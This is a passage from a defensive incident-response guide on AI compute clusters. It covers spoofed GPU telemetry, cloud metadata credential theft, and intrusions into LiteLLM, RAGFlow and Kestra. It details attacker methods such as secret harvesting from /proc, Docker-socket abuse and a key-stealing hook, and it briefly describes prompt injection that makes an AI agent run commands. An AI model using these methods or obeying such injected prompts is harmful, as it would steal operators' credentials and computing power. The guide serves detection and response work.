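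Ray adds another possible explanation because it tracks both how busy a GPU is and how many GPUs its jobs have requested. If a miner uses a GPU without requesting it through Ray, the number of requested GPUs stays at zero. An intruder can do this without altering any software, and a developer's program can do it by accident.

Oligo found miners on compromised machines, so it is plausible that the attackers hid their activity deliberately. But the zero reading alone doesn't show whether they falsified the measurement, bypassed Ray's scheduler or had a program that was idle then. In the SANSAR case, by contrast, Elastic found the altered library itself.

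An investigator who sees the same combination should record several minutes of utilisation, power and memory, then identify the process holding the memory. If power stays near the GPU's limit while utilisation stays at zero, the utilisation reading is probably false. If both stay low, the process may just be waiting.

### A flaw that could crash the exporter

An intruder who can't falsify the readings may be able to stop them. In July 2026, NVIDIA published a bulletin about CVE-2026-47483, a flaw that let anyone who could reach DCGM Exporter crash it without a password. The exporter included web pages that developers use to study its performance. Some pages kept each request open for as long as the caller chose, so many requests at once could exhaust the exporter's memory.

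*High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reports that researchers at Lava found the flaw. In four scans between March and May 2026, they found more than 2,000 servers, with over 12,000 GPUs between them, that exposed the exporter to the internet. About a quarter of the servers, roughly 500, were vulnerable because they also exposed the pages that could crash it. The researchers first blamed careless operators, but then reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's unmodified official container.

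All 2,000 servers, whether or not an attacker could crash them, sent their readings unencrypted to anyone who requested them. The readings showed the GPU models, how busy the GPUs were and whether they had errors, which could help an intruder choose a target. The exporter has supported encryption and authentication since January 2024, but operators have to set them up.

NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Release Notes* (2026) show that version 4.8.2 (7 May) disabled the performance pages by default and version 4.8.3 (15 July) strengthened the checks on the option to enable them. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists 4.8.2 as both affected and fixed, so it is simplest to install 4.8.3 or later and leave the pages off. Operators should also limit port 9400 to the machines that collect readings, since the update does not stop strangers from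 accessing those readings.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) reports no known exploitation of the flaw when NVIDIA published it on 28 July. But monitoring services can create worse risks than a crash. AMD disclosed a flaw in its own GPU exporter that could let a remote attacker change the GPU's configuration, though only where operators had installed the Debian package.

On Kubernetes, a crashed exporter normally restarts, so an attack may appear as repeated short gaps in the monitoring data. If the exporter exceeded its memory limit, the pod's status will show this for a time. An ordinary bug can cause the same crashes, and NVIDIA's September release fixed one that made the exporter's memory use grow. Connection records can help an investigator distinguish an attack from a bug, because an attack would need many requests to port 9400 just before the crash.

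### Alerts on missing data

A common alert warns the operator when a GPU exceeds a set power or temperature. This alert never fires if the readings stop, so the operator also needs one that fires when data is missing. A basic version of this second alert is easy to set up in Prometheus, which records whether each attempt to fetch readings succeeded.

This alert covers only nodes on Prometheus's target list, so it won't fire if someone removes a node from the list. Comparing the list daily with an independent inventory of the nodes catches such removals. The alert should also fire when any important reading is missing, because an exporter can stop publishing power readings and still answer every request successfully.

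The main drawback of alerting on missing data is false alarms, because readings also stop when nodes restart, engineers update drivers, or cloud software deletes unused machines. With readings every 30 seconds, an operator might wait for four missed readings before alerting anyone, then prioritize nodes that are still sending network traffic. The alert would then miss a one-minute gap. No alert on missing data would catch SANSAR, whose false readings kept arriving on time.

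### Stopped logs and altered login records

Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* (2026) covers a cryptomining campaign that the security company Group-IB identified in May and described on 30 July. The intruders entered the victim's network through a trusted outside organisation and gained administrator rights. They then stopped the main logging services and altered the login records, leaving little trace on disk of how they had gained those rights.

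The intruders also used their administrator rights to act as several ordinary users and placed scheduled tasks in those accounts. If an administrator cleaned up only the main account, the tasks in the others would bring the miner back. The miner deleted its own program file after starting and kept running in memory, so a disk scan would not find it.

As far as the published account shows, the victim was not an AI cluster, but Linux compute nodes keep the same kinds of records. One sign to look for is a running process whose program file no longer exists. A software update can also cause this by replacing a file that a process is still using, so an investigator should check when the last update ran.

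Group-IB recommends sending logs in real time to an outside system that intruders can't alter. If the victim had done this, the intruders could have changed the copies on the server but not those already sent. Investigators could then have compared the two, and an entry missing from only one would have shown that somebody had edited the records. The account that a node uses to send logs should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, because an intruder on the node will probably obtain that account's password or key.

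Storage is the most predictable cost. If 1,000 nodes each produced 1 GB of logs a day, keeping the logs uncompressed for 90 days would take 90 TB. Logs may also contain passwords and users' data, which makes the central store a target too.

Even with remote logging, an intruder who gains administrator rights can send false entries or stop the logging service, and a rootkit may hide events from sensors on the same node. Entries sent before the intruder gained those rights are therefore the most reliable. If a node that normally sends hundreds of entries an hour suddenly sends none, that should set off an alert, even if its GPU readings look normal.

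### Comparing GPU power with an outside meter

Miners who falsify the power reading still draw the power, so an out-of-band measurement, taken by equipment that the node's operating system cannot alter, can reveal the gap between reported and actual use. The equipment might be a metered power strip in the rack or the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate processor that lets administrators control a server remotely.

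The BMC is convenient because many servers already have one that reads their power supplies, but an intruder may be able to compromise it. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and built nine working exploits. *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces* (Mitchell, 2026) covers how many of these systems are reachable from the internet. On many servers, an operating system administrator can also send commands to the BMC from inside the server. A metered power strip on a separate management network usually provides a more independent power reading.

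Suppose that a node has eight GPUs and somebody has installed a layer like SANSAR's. Each GPU reports 150 watts on average, but actually draws about 550 while mining. The operator compares ten-minute averages, so that short peaks and small clock differences matter less. All the figures and margins below are assumptions for the example:

| Quantity | Power | Error margin |
|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs, as reported | 1,200 W | ±60 W |
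| CPUs, memory, fans and other parts, from earlier tests | 1,500 W | ±400 W |
| Losses in the power supplies | 170 W | ±60 W |
| Expected total | 2,870 W | ±520 W |
| Metered total | 6,280 W | ±125 W |
| Difference | 3,410 W | ±645 W |

Adding the margins together assumes the worst case for every error. Even then, at least 2,765 watts remain unexplained. If the node's two CPUs can draw no more than 350 watts each, they can't account for the difference, and neither can ordinary changes in fan speed. The reported GPU power is almost certainly false, unless the operator has matched the meter to the wrong node.

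If only one GPU is mining and the other seven report their power correctly, the meter would show about 425 watts more than expected. The check would miss the miner because the margin for that comparison is almost 590 watts. Most of the margin comes from the other parts of the node, so the operator could narrow it by measuring how their power changes with CPU load and fan speed. A CPU miner might still be hard to find because its power would look like ordinary variation.

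The method needs meters for individual outlets and an accurate record of which node uses which outlet. Servers often have two or more power supplies on separate strips, so the operator has to add their readings. Customers who rent machines usually can't see the meters and would have to ask the cloud provider. The comparison also won't detect an intruder who runs a model on GPUs without altering the power readings, as on node 5.

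### Checking the library and the boot image

A hash can reveal that someone has changed a file even when the program still works normally. For NVML, the operator compares the hash of the library on each node with the hash of the copy in NVIDIA's package for the same driver version. The comparison takes little computing time, but the operator has to update the list of approved hashes with every driver update and store it where the nodes can't write to it.

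The library's hash can be correct while a monitoring program loads a different copy, so investigators should also check which files the running program has loaded. The malware Censys describes includes a rootkit that loads its own code into other programs, and checking only the original file could miss that type of interference.

Boot images are harder to compare because Linux often builds the initramfs separately on each machine. Two healthy nodes may have different hashes, and an ordinary kernel or driver update changes them. An organisation can avoid this by building one image centrally and giving it to every node, but it must then rebuild and test that image for every update. Some servers also have a security chip that records hashes during startup and can send signed copies to another machine. These hashes can reveal a changed boot image only if the startup software measures the initramfs.

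A kernel that accepts only signed modules can block many rootkits. But a GPU node that builds its own driver may also hold a key for signing modules, which an intruder with administrator rights could use to sign a rootkit. The signing should therefore happen on a separate build machine.

A rootkit can also interfere with the tool that calculates the hashes by showing it a clean file or hiding the altered one. Comparing two sources that should agree is one way to detect this. In a conference presentation, Sandfly Security (2025) used a script to reveal a kernel module that was missing from the normal list. Text in the module's file mentioned hiding folders and network connections and named a backdoor program. Sandfly recommended copying the file to an isolated machine before examining it.

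Disagreement between two sources on a node is useful evidence. But a rootkit may have altered both to agree, so a clean result from a suspicious node needs confirmation from a trusted system that reads its disk.

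## Metadata access, stolen credentials and compromised gateways

The intruder on node 5 may have taken credentials as well as computing power, and stolen credentials can keep working after an administrator kills the intruder's programs. If node 5 is a rented cloud machine, the easiest credentials to steal are the temporary ones that the instance metadata service provides to software on the machine without requiring a password. Services such as AI gateways also hold credentials in their settings, memory and databases.

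### How a node gets temporary credentials

A training job needs permission to read its data from cloud storage. Operators could put a permanent key on every node, but anyone who copied such a key could use it until somebody cancelled it. Cloud providers therefore let a machine fetch short-lived credentials. On AWS, Amazon's cloud, the process works like this:

1. An administrator attaches a role, which is a named set of permissions, to the machine.
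2. A program on the machine sends a web request to 169.254.169.254, an address that every AWS machine uses for its own metadata service. The program is usually one of Amazon's software libraries, which do this routinely, as AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance metadata* explains.
3. The service returns the role's name and then a set of temporary keys with an expiry time.
4. The program signs its requests to storage and other services with those keys, and fetches new ones before they expire.

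The original version of the metadata service, IMDSv1, returns a node's credentials in response to one simple web request. This makes it vulnerable to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a web application into fetching an address the attacker chooses. If the application fetches the metadata address and displays the result, the attacker gets the node's credentials without running any code on the node.

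The newer version, IMDSv2, requires a session token. A program gets the token by sending a PUT request, a type of web request that forgery flaws rarely let an attacker send, and must include the token in every later request. According to AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works*, the service also rejects PUT requests that carry a header many proxies add. A token lasts up to six hours, and AWS says it works only on the machine where the session began.

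That last restriction covers the session token but not the role's temporary keys. An intruder who can run code on the node can request a session token, use it to get the keys, and then use the keys from anywhere unless the role's policy limits where they work.

### Why a container can reach the service

A container on a cloud node normally sends its traffic through the node, so it can often reach the node's metadata service. AWS tries to control this with a hop limit on the reply that carries the session token. Each time a physical or virtual network forwards the reply, the number of hops left falls by one, and at zero the network discards the reply. With a limit of 1, the reply reaches a program directly on the node but not one in a container behind a virtual network.

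The hop limit has no effect on a container that shares the node's network or has its own network interface. Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025) describes tests of three network modes in ECS, Amazon's container service, with tokens required and a hop limit of 1. The limit blocked containers behind Docker's virtual network, but containers in the other two modes could still reach the metadata service. AWS recommends one of those two modes, which needs a separate setting to block access. For containers that share the node's network, Latacora found no practical way to block the node's credentials and still let the container use its own role.

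Kubernetes has the same exception. AWS's *EKS Auto Mode data plane* describes a managed Kubernetes service that fixes the hop limit at 1, which stops ordinary pods from getting the node's credentials. Pods that use the node's network can still get them. Training jobs often use the node's network to get the full speed of its adapters, so the hop limit may not cover the pods on the most expensive machines.

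The defaults also differ. According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, Amazon Linux 2023 requires tokens but sets the hop limit to 2 so that containers can use the service. *imds_http_hop_limit*, from the deployment platform vendor Convox, gives a default limit of 3 with tokens optional. Convox also warns that the hop limit affects only token replies. If an operator lowers the limit to 1 but leaves tokens optional, a container can still get the credentials with a tokenless request.

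An investigator needs to know which metadata service settings applied during the intrusion. According to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*, a value set at launch overrides the account's default, and users with permission can change the settings while the machine is running. CloudTrail records these changes.

Even a node role with modest permissions can lead an attacker to stronger roles. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, the node role's permissions include attaching network interfaces and looking up information about other machines, according to AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata*. Latacora describes ECScape, an attack on Amazon ECS in which a container with few permissions takes the node's credentials and uses them to pose as the agent that manages containers on that machine. Amazon's control plane then sends it the credentials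 of every task on the machine. An investigator who finds that one ECS container reached the metadata service should therefore consider the credentials of all tasks on that machine exposed.

### Google Cloud and Azure

Google's managed Kubernetes service, GKE, can run its own metadata server on each node. According to Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE*, this server intercepts a pod's request and gets a signed token from the Kubernetes API server. The token identifies the pod's service account, and the metadata server exchanges it for a Google access token that lasts an hour by default. The pod therefore gets its own permissions instead of the node's. If the operator has not enabled Workload Identity Federation, pods have full access to the node's metadata by default, according to Trend Micro.

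Azure can check which program is making a metadata request. *Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)* (Shaik, 2025) describes an agent on the machine that uses eBPF to identify the calling process and signs the request if the process is on a list of approved programs. The metadata service rejects unsigned requests.

Shaik calls this a "default-closed" model, but the customer has to turn it on, according to Microsoft's *MSP feature configuration*, a guide from the preview period. Its audit mode logs each caller and lets every request through. The standard rules copy Azure's older, often permissive ones, so an intruder's request may count as authorised, though the log still records who made it.

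| | AWS | Google Cloud (GKE) | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection | Session token and hop limit | A separate identity for each pod | Approval of each calling process |
| Main gap | Containers on the node's network, or tokens left optional | Pods on the node's network, or the feature left off | The feature left off, or rules that allow too much |
| Built-in record of the calling process | None | None in the ordinary request path | A log on the machine's own disk |

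None of these protections stops an intruder from using a compromised service's own identity. If a gateway has permission to call a model or read a storage bucket, code running inside the gateway normally has the same permission.

### Which records show a metadata request

AWS flow logs do not record metadata requests. AWS's *Flow log limitations* lists traffic to and from 169.254.169.254 among the exclusions, so an empty search is not evidence that no one took credentials. On GKE, traffic to the metadata server never leaves the machine that hosts the pod, so equipment elsewhere on the network can't capture it either.

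| AWS record | Does it cover metadata requests? | What it can tell an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Flow logs | No | Where the node connected afterwards |
| Traffic Mirroring, which copies packets for inspection | No | The content of other traffic |
| CloudTrail | No | What someone later did with the credentials |
| Count of tokenless requests | Only requests without a token | How many there were, but not which process made them |
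| IMDS Packet Analyzer, an open-source tool | Only requests without a token | Which software made them |
| Host sensor | Yes, if its rules cover the address | The process, its parents and its container |

AWS's *Traffic Mirroring limitations* confirms that Traffic Mirroring does not copy traffic to the instance metadata service. Gibbs points out that CloudTrail records only the API calls made later with credentials obtained from that service.

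AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2* explains that the MetadataNoToken metric counts metadata requests made without a token on machines where tokens are optional. Once an operator requires tokens, that metric stops and MetadataNoTokenRejected counts the refused requests instead. An alert that uses only MetadataNoToken will therefore stop working after the change. A refused request on a machine with fully updated software is worth checking, because an intruder may be trying an old method.

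Neither count includes requests from an intruder who obtains a token first. Both can also rise without an intrusion. Some Amazon libraries try IMDSv2, get no reply because of the hop limit and fall back to a tokenless request, so a sudden rise may mean that an engineer changed the hop limit.

Datadog Security Labs describes a CloudTrail field, ec2RoleDelivery, that shows which version of the metadata service supplied the credentials behind an API call. If a role has always used version 2 and a call appears with version 1 credentials, someone made a tokenless metadata request on one of its machines. An operator can also write a policy that blocks any API call made with version 1 credentials.

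### Telling a training library's request from theft

A metadata request is usually harmless. A training program requests credentials when it starts reading data and again before they expire. Google's libraries, for example, refresh a token when it has less than 3 minutes and 45 seconds left, so a job that constantly reads from storage should make a request roughly once an hour. AWS says that most applications that still make tokenless requests do so when a machine starts or shuts down.

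A credential request at an unusual time is only a weak sign of intrusion, because a worker that crashes and restarts will request credentials again. The process that made the request is stronger evidence. A training worker normally calls the metadata service from inside its own Python process. A download tool started from a shell six hours into the run has much less reason to call it, although some start-up scripts use the same tool to look up the machine's region. If the job has its own identity, a request for the node's role is suspicious whichever process makes it.

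The best confirmation of theft is how the credentials are used afterwards. A node normally uses its role for a small set of API calls, which come from the node's own address or from the gateway the cluster uses to reach the internet. Calls from an unfamiliar address suggest theft, once the investigator has ruled out a new proxy or a change in network routing. But if an intruder uses the credentials on the node itself, or through a tunnel that ends there, the calls will come from an expected address.

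When an intruder uses stolen credentials, an unusual action may be the only clue. Sysdig describes an intruder who used a stolen AWS identity with read-only access to list stored secrets, storage buckets, databases, machines and the account's Bedrock models. Many of those calls are ordinary individually, but a training role that has only ever read one dataset has no reason to make all of them in an hour. Intruders can also use stolen credentials directly for cryptomining. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that used compromised AWS credentials to mine on customers' accounts, beginning on 2 November 2025.

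Suppose that the invented cluster runs on AWS and its Ray pods use the nodes' network. The auditor searches the host sensor's events for the metadata address, then looks for matching API calls in CloudTrail:

| Time | Node | Process that made the request | Later use of the credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every few hours | 4 and 5 | The cloud provider's logging agent | Sends logs from the node's address |
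| 00:10:20 | 4 | Python, inside the researcher's notebook session | Unlocks an encrypted dataset from the node's address |
| 23:38:14 | 5 | A download tool, started by the reverse shell | From 23:52, lists storage buckets and Bedrock models from an unfamiliar outside address |

The first two are routine. The third links the shell on node 5 to activity in the cloud account, so the incident is no longer limited to one machine. CloudTrail doesn't log file reads by default, so it may not show whether the intruder also copied files from those buckets.

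### Secrets outside the metadata service

Intruders can often find credentials without contacting the metadata service. Linux exposes the environment variables a program started with, which often include passwords, in a file under /proc. A container's main program usually runs as process 1, so its variables are in /proc/1/environ, which any process running as the same user can normally read.

On Kubernetes, a pod may also have a service-account token mounted as a file. Microsoft (2026) found in data from its cloud security product that many AI deployments run on Kubernetes, so these tokens are a common target. Ordinary software also reads the file, and only a sensor that records file access shows which process opened it. If someone uses the token, the Kubernetes audit log can show the service account's name and the caller's address.

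Access to a container socket is more dangerous than access to a single token. Software that can use Docker's socket can list every container on the machine, read their environment variables and start a new container with access to the machine's disk, so it effectively has administrator rights over the node. Automation tools sometimes have this access because they need to start containers for their users.

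Gateways such as LiteLLM store provider and virtual keys in a database. An intruder with the database password can connect from another machine and copy these records, and a sensor on the gateway would not record the queries. Investigators can look for the intruder's connection in the database's own connection log.

### Microsoft's three cases

Microsoft's investigations, published in August 2026, show intruders using most of these sources.

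Microsoft assesses "with high confidence" that the intruder probably got in through the exposed LiteLLM gateway. Its account is consistent with an attack that combined two flaws. CVE-2026-42271 let a logged-in user run commands through a feature for testing connections to outside tools, and CVE-2026-48710 could let an outsider reach that feature without logging in.

The gateway process then started shells and Python commands. The first payload read /proc/1/environ, picked out values that looked like secrets and sent them to the intruder's server. It tried three download tools in turn, so blocking one would not have stopped it. It looked for the provider keys, the master key, login details for the gateway's Azure database and passwords to the web interface.

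A later Python command installed the software needed to connect to the database, if it was missing, and copied the tables of models and virtual keys. It sent the results to a callback service in small encoded pieces. A defender watching only for large transfers could easily have missed this, because a table of keys is very small.

The intruder also installed mining components and tuned the processor for them. Microsoft lists the miner deployment as observed activity but, unlike in the Kestra case, describes no traffic from this machine to a mining pool. The evidence for stolen credentials is more detailed than the evidence for profitable mining.

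**RAGFlow.** Microsoft has high confidence that the intruder probably entered through the exposed application, but low confidence about which flaw let them run code. It names several candidates without choosing one. RAGFlow handles the relevant requests inside one process, so Microsoft's sensors could not show which part of the program had failed.

Several days after RAGFlow fetched the intruder's web address, the intruder ran Python code in the container, found where RAGFlow was installed and added a hidden file there. The intruder also changed RAGFlow's start-up code to load this file whenever the service started. The file placed a hook on the function that saves a customer's model settings, so the intruder's code ran whenever that function did.

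The hook sent the intruder each new or changed provider key, along with the provider, model name and address. If sending failed, the hook suppressed the error and RAGFlow kept running normally. Microsoft saw no interactive reverse shell and no miner, so monitoring for high CPU use would have found nothing. Replacing the stolen keys without removing the hook would have sent the new keys to the intruder.

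The hook captured keys that customers entered after it was installed. But the intruder could already run code inside an application that stores older keys, so an investigator should treat those as exposed too, even without evidence that anyone copied them.

**Kestra.** Microsoft has high confidence that the intruder probably exploited CVE-2026-49869, which let an outsider bypass the login. In its summary table, Microsoft is more cautious and describes the flaw only as providing "relevant public vulnerability context". Once past the login, the intruder created a workflow that ran a shell on the worker machine. Kestra workflows are designed to run commands, so the intruder didn't need another flaw.

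Two shell sessions ran close together. Most of the activity was in the second, where the attacker used the Docker socket to read the environment variables of other containers, then downloaded the XMRig miner, renamed it and connected it to a mining pool. Microsoft also lists a reverse shell to a rented server. A later workflow downloaded a script straight into a shell, without saving it as a file, and stored the encoded results in Kestra's own key-value store. An investigator who searched only the disk for stolen data would have missed these results, so the application's stored values and workflow history need checking as well.

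Microsoft concludes that all three cases involved credential theft, persistent access and making money from computing power. The last of these doesn't quite fit its own account of the RAGFlow case, where it saw no cryptocurrency miner, so credential theft is the better common factor.

### A shell, followed by secrets

In all three cases, the AI service started a shell or a Python interpreter, and then something running under that service tried to reach secrets. Microsoft recommends looking for the two events together. The combination is much more useful than either event alone, because an administrator may open a shell in a gateway to fix it, and the gateway reads its database password every time it starts.

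One of Microsoft's searches finds shells, download tools and Python processes started by LiteLLM, RAGFlow or Kestra, and keeps those whose commands contain suspicious terms such as /proc/1/environ. It is a good starting point for LiteLLM, but most of its terms come from the LiteLLM case and none refers to the Docker socket, so it could miss the theft from containers running alongside Kestra. It also searches only command text, so a script with an ordinary name could read the same secrets without a match. Sensor records of opened files and socket connections would cover both gaps.

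Investigators need to adjust the first half of the signal for each service, as with inference servers and notebooks. A single shell under a gateway deserves attention, but Kestra may start thousands of shells a day. In Kestra, an investigator can compare each workflow with the approved ones, as with the job list, and look for access to the socket or to secrets that the workflow doesn't need.

In the RAGFlow case, the shell-and-secrets pattern was visible while the intruder installed the hook, but afterwards the hook ran inside the normal service and needed no new process. If sensor records are kept for only a week, an investigator who arrives in the second week may have to find the hook by comparing the application's files with those in the approved image.

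### What Wiz's honeypots recorded

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes 2026 attacks on honeypots that ran LiteLLM, Langflow, Ollama and other AI software. Attackers used the same LiteLLM feature as in Microsoft's case, which tests a connection to a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to use outside software. They supplied a fake tool that installed a miner and then gave the correct reply, so LiteLLM reported a successful test. A successful connection test in the gateway's log therefore doesn't prove that the tool was genuine.

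They also exploited CVE-2026-59822, a separate flaw that Wiz had discovered. When LiteLLM failed to validate a certain type of login token, it granted unrestricted access to its MCP gateway instead of refusing the request, so even a one-character token worked. Such tokens are easy to search for if the gateway or a proxy in front of it logs enough detail about each request.

Other attackers tried LiteLLM's default master key. When it worked, they asked the model to name itself, which would help them decide whether to steal the provider key or run their own requests through the gateway. A single short question about the model's identity is suspicious if it comes from an unknown address using the master key, though developers often send the same question as a test.

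Wiz reports that attackers extracted the master key from the running gateway's memory, but the command it published doesn't quite support this. The command starts a new Python process, which loads its own copy of LiteLLM's code and can't read values that exist only in the running gateway. That process could still get a key if the code loads it from a shared setting. The command is good evidence that the attackers knew where LiteLLM keeps its master key, but weaker evidence that they obtained a key by running it.

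Wiz also describes "blind prompt injection", in which an attacker sends an AI agent a prompt to run a command. The command looks up a unique domain name so the attacker can confirm that it ran, much like ShadowRay's first probe. Wiz saw the resulting processes but did not capture the prompts, so it inferred how the attack began. A shell started by an AI agent and a lookup of an unfamiliar domain are worth investigating even when the cause is uncertain.

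Honeypots attract people who scan the internet for exposed servers, so they reveal little about intruders who start with a stolen employee password. Wiz also doesn't report how many attacks there were or how many succeeded. Its findings show which methods attackers are using, but not how common those methods are at real organisations.

### Darktrace's gateway case

*When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes the security company Darktrace's June 2026 investigation of a real gateway connected to Bedrock. The machine, named LiteLLM-Proxy, accepted SSH connections from the whole internet and received many short ones, mostly from a single address. On 12 June it downloaded 3.42 MB from an outside server that appeared to host a ZIP file containing the cryptocurrency miner XMRig. A few minutes later, it began connecting repeatedly to a mining pool, in traffic that resembled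 older cloud intrusions.

This looks like a successful password-guessing attack, but Darktrace could not confirm that anyone had logged in. It had no logs from the machine itself, so it also couldn't see which process had downloaded or started the miner. It found no evidence of an attack through a known LiteLLM flaw.

Wiz's findings make that second route more plausible. Wiz lists the address of the download server in Darktrace's case as the server that supplied miners in the attacks on LiteLLM's testing feature. In both cases, the machine fetched a ZIP file over an unencrypted connection. The match doesn't settle the question, because the same group may have used several ways in, or several groups may have shared the server. Still, an investigator should check the gateway's request logs before blaming SSH.

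The next day, someone used a permanent access key belonging to a different identity in the same AWS account. The calls came from an IP address in Vietnam, although most of that identity's earlier activity had come from Amazon's addresses. The caller checked how much email the account could send, failed to list or use Bedrock models, and tried to create a user with a meaningless name.

Darktrace says the evidence is insufficient to link the two events. The intruder may have found the key on the gateway, but it could also have leaked weeks earlier from a laptop or a code repository. Investigators could test the link by checking whether the gateway ever held that key or could read it from somewhere else, which requires a list of everything the gateway could reach.

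### Listing every credential a service could reach

An investigator should make this list even if there is no sign that the intruder took anything, because copying a key may leave no trace. The list should describe the service as it was during the intrusion, since a clean replacement may have different permissions.

1. **List what the service held.** Check its environment variables, configuration files, mounted tokens, SSH keys and memory. Record where each secret was and which user could read it, but keep the secret itself out of the list.
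2. **Add the identities it could use.** Include its own cloud role and, if it could reach the node's metadata service, the node's role. Puma Security's *Auditing AWS EKS Pod Permissions* describes ways to match pods on Amazon's Kubernetes service to their cloud permissions.
3. **Add its neighbours.** If the intruder had administrator rights or could use a container socket, include the credentials of every container that ran on the node in that period.
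4. **Follow each credential to the next one.** A database password may open a table of keys, and a cloud role may open a storage bucket that contains another password. Continue until a pass finds nothing new.
5. **Add secrets that passed through.** A hook like the one in RAGFlow can capture keys that customers enter during the intrusion, even if the service never stores them.
6. **Check for use.** For each credential, find the log that would show its use and search from the earliest possible date of the break-in. Note whether the evidence shows theft, shows only that the intruder could have taken it, or is missing.

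For an invented LiteLLM gateway on AWS, the result might look like this:

| Credential | How the intruder could reach it | What it opens | Where its use would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three provider keys | Gateway's environment | Models at three companies | Each provider's usage records |
| Master key | Gateway's environment | The gateway's settings and the power to issue new keys | Gateway logs |
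| Database password | Gateway's environment | Tables of models and virtual keys | Database connection log |
| 240 virtual keys | Gateway's database | Models, within each key's budget | Gateway request logs |
| Kubernetes token | File mounted in the pod | Settings of other pods in the same project | Kubernetes audit log |
| Node's role | Metadata service | Two storage buckets | CloudTrail |
| Image registry password | Old backup in one of the buckets | Permission to replace the cluster's images | Registry log |

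The registry password is the easiest credential to miss, because the gateway never held or used it. The investigator finds it only by checking what the node's role could read. It may also be the most damaging, since an intruder could use it to replace an approved image and return through the next training job.

On Google Cloud, step 2 may extend to other clusters. Clusters in the same project share an identity pool, and Google treats service accounts with the same name and namespace (a named division of a Kubernetes cluster) as one identity. A compromised service in one cluster can therefore have permissions that an administrator granted for another.

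Responders can also use the list to decide which credentials to replace first. In this example, the registry password and the master key come before a virtual key with a five-dollar budget.

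## What evidence to preserve and in what order

The auditor has linked the model running on node 5 to a reverse shell and to the theft of the node's cloud credentials. Many of the records that support this finding are already on other machines. But the program itself, its latest prompts and its open connections exist only on node 5, and some of the control plane's records will expire within the hour. Some of this evidence would be lost before the responders could copy everything, so they have to decide what to copy first.

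### The order of volatility

Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, advise administrators to start with whatever will disappear soonest. They call this the order of volatility, and for a typical computer it runs as follows:

1. Processor registers and cache
2. Network tables, the list of processes, kernel statistics and memory
3. Temporary file systems
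4. Disks
5. Logs and monitoring data on other machines
6. Physical configuration and network layout
7. Archival media

GPU memory belongs in the second group, next to host memory (the node's ordinary RAM). Brezinski and Killalea put logs on other machines after disks, which makes sense for a log server that keeps everything for months. On an AI cluster, however, Kubernetes events and Ray's job list may disappear long before a node's disk does, so collecting them after the disk risks losing them.

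A second person can export the control plane's records from another machine, so doing this early need not delay work on the node. Brezinski and Killalea recommend dividing the work this way, with each person working step by step on a single system.

The best order for collecting evidence depends on size as well as volatility. A list of processes and connections takes seconds to save, while a full copy of host memory can take 15 minutes. It is usually best to save small, short-lived items first, even if something much larger is equally volatile.

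### What to save and how long it lasts

The lifetimes below are defaults, and an operator may have changed any of them.

| Artifact | Where it lives | Default lifetime | How to copy it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | On the GPU | Until the process ends | Checkpoint the process | Which model or data was loaded? |
| Host memory | The node's RAM | Until power-off, though Linux reuses freed parts at any time | Memory-capture tool, writing to another machine | What were the programs doing, and were any hidden? |
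| Processes and connections | The kernel | Until each one ends | Trusted tools, with output sent off the node | What is running, and what is it contacting? |
| A container's changed files | The node's disk | Until the kubelet removes the container | Container checkpoint, or a copy of the changed files | What did the intruder add or alter? |
| Container logs | The node's disk | About 50 MB per container, while the pod exists | Copy the log folder | What did the program print? |
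| System logs | The node's disk | Until rotation | Copy the files, and fetch any forwarded copies | Who logged in, and which services started? |
| Disks | Local drives or network volumes | Until someone wipes or deletes them | Snapshot or bit-level copy | Which files existed, including deleted ones? |
| Job definitions and pod specifications | etcd, the control plane's database | Until a person or cleanup rule deletes them | Export each object in full, including its status | What did someone ask the cluster to run? |
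| Submitted code packages | Ray's metadata service, node caches or a storage bucket | Until cleanup or a restart | Download and hash each package | What code did the job bring with it? |
| Scheduler records | Slurm's accounting database or Ray's job list | Indefinitely in Slurm, if accounting is on; until the metadata service stops in Ray | Export with an explicit start date | Which jobs ran, and where? |
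| Image and digest | Pod status, node cache and registry | Digest in the status: as long as the pod. Image: until cleanup | Record the digest, then save that exact image | Exactly which software ran? |
| Cluster events | etcd | One hour | Export immediately | When did pods start, fail or move? |
| Kubernetes audit log | The API server's disk or a log store | No log until an operator sets one up | Copy the files to protected storage | Who asked the control plane to do what? |
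| etcd snapshots | Backup storage | None until an operator takes one | Take a new one and protect the old ones | What did the cluster look like earlier? |
| Cloud audit trail | The cloud account | 90 days in CloudTrail's event history | Export to a separate account | How did anyone use the stolen credentials? |
| Registry pulls and pushes | The registry's log | Depends on the registry | Export the log | Who downloaded or replaced an image? |
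| Experiment-tracker runs | The tracker's server | Usually until a user deletes them | Export settings, code version and results | Does a researcher's run explain the activity? |
| Model checkpoints and their hashes | Shared storage | Until the job or its owner deletes old ones | Snapshot the storage, then hash the files | Did anyone alter the weights? |
| GPU telemetry | The monitoring database | 15 days in Prometheus | Export the raw readings | When were the GPUs busy? |

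The Kubernetes 1.35 reference page for *kube-apiserver* confirms the one-hour limit on events. By default, the API server also has etcd discard old versions of its records every five minutes. If an intruder deletes a pod at 02:00, a snapshot taken at 02:15 will probably not contain it. An earlier snapshot might, so responders should protect old backups as well as making a new one. On a managed Kubernetes service, customers usually can't reach etcd and have to export objects through the API server.

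The audit log can have gaps even at a site that turned it on. If an operator has set the server to shorten large entries, it removes the request and response from any entry over about 100 KB, so the log could be missing the command for a job with a long embedded script.

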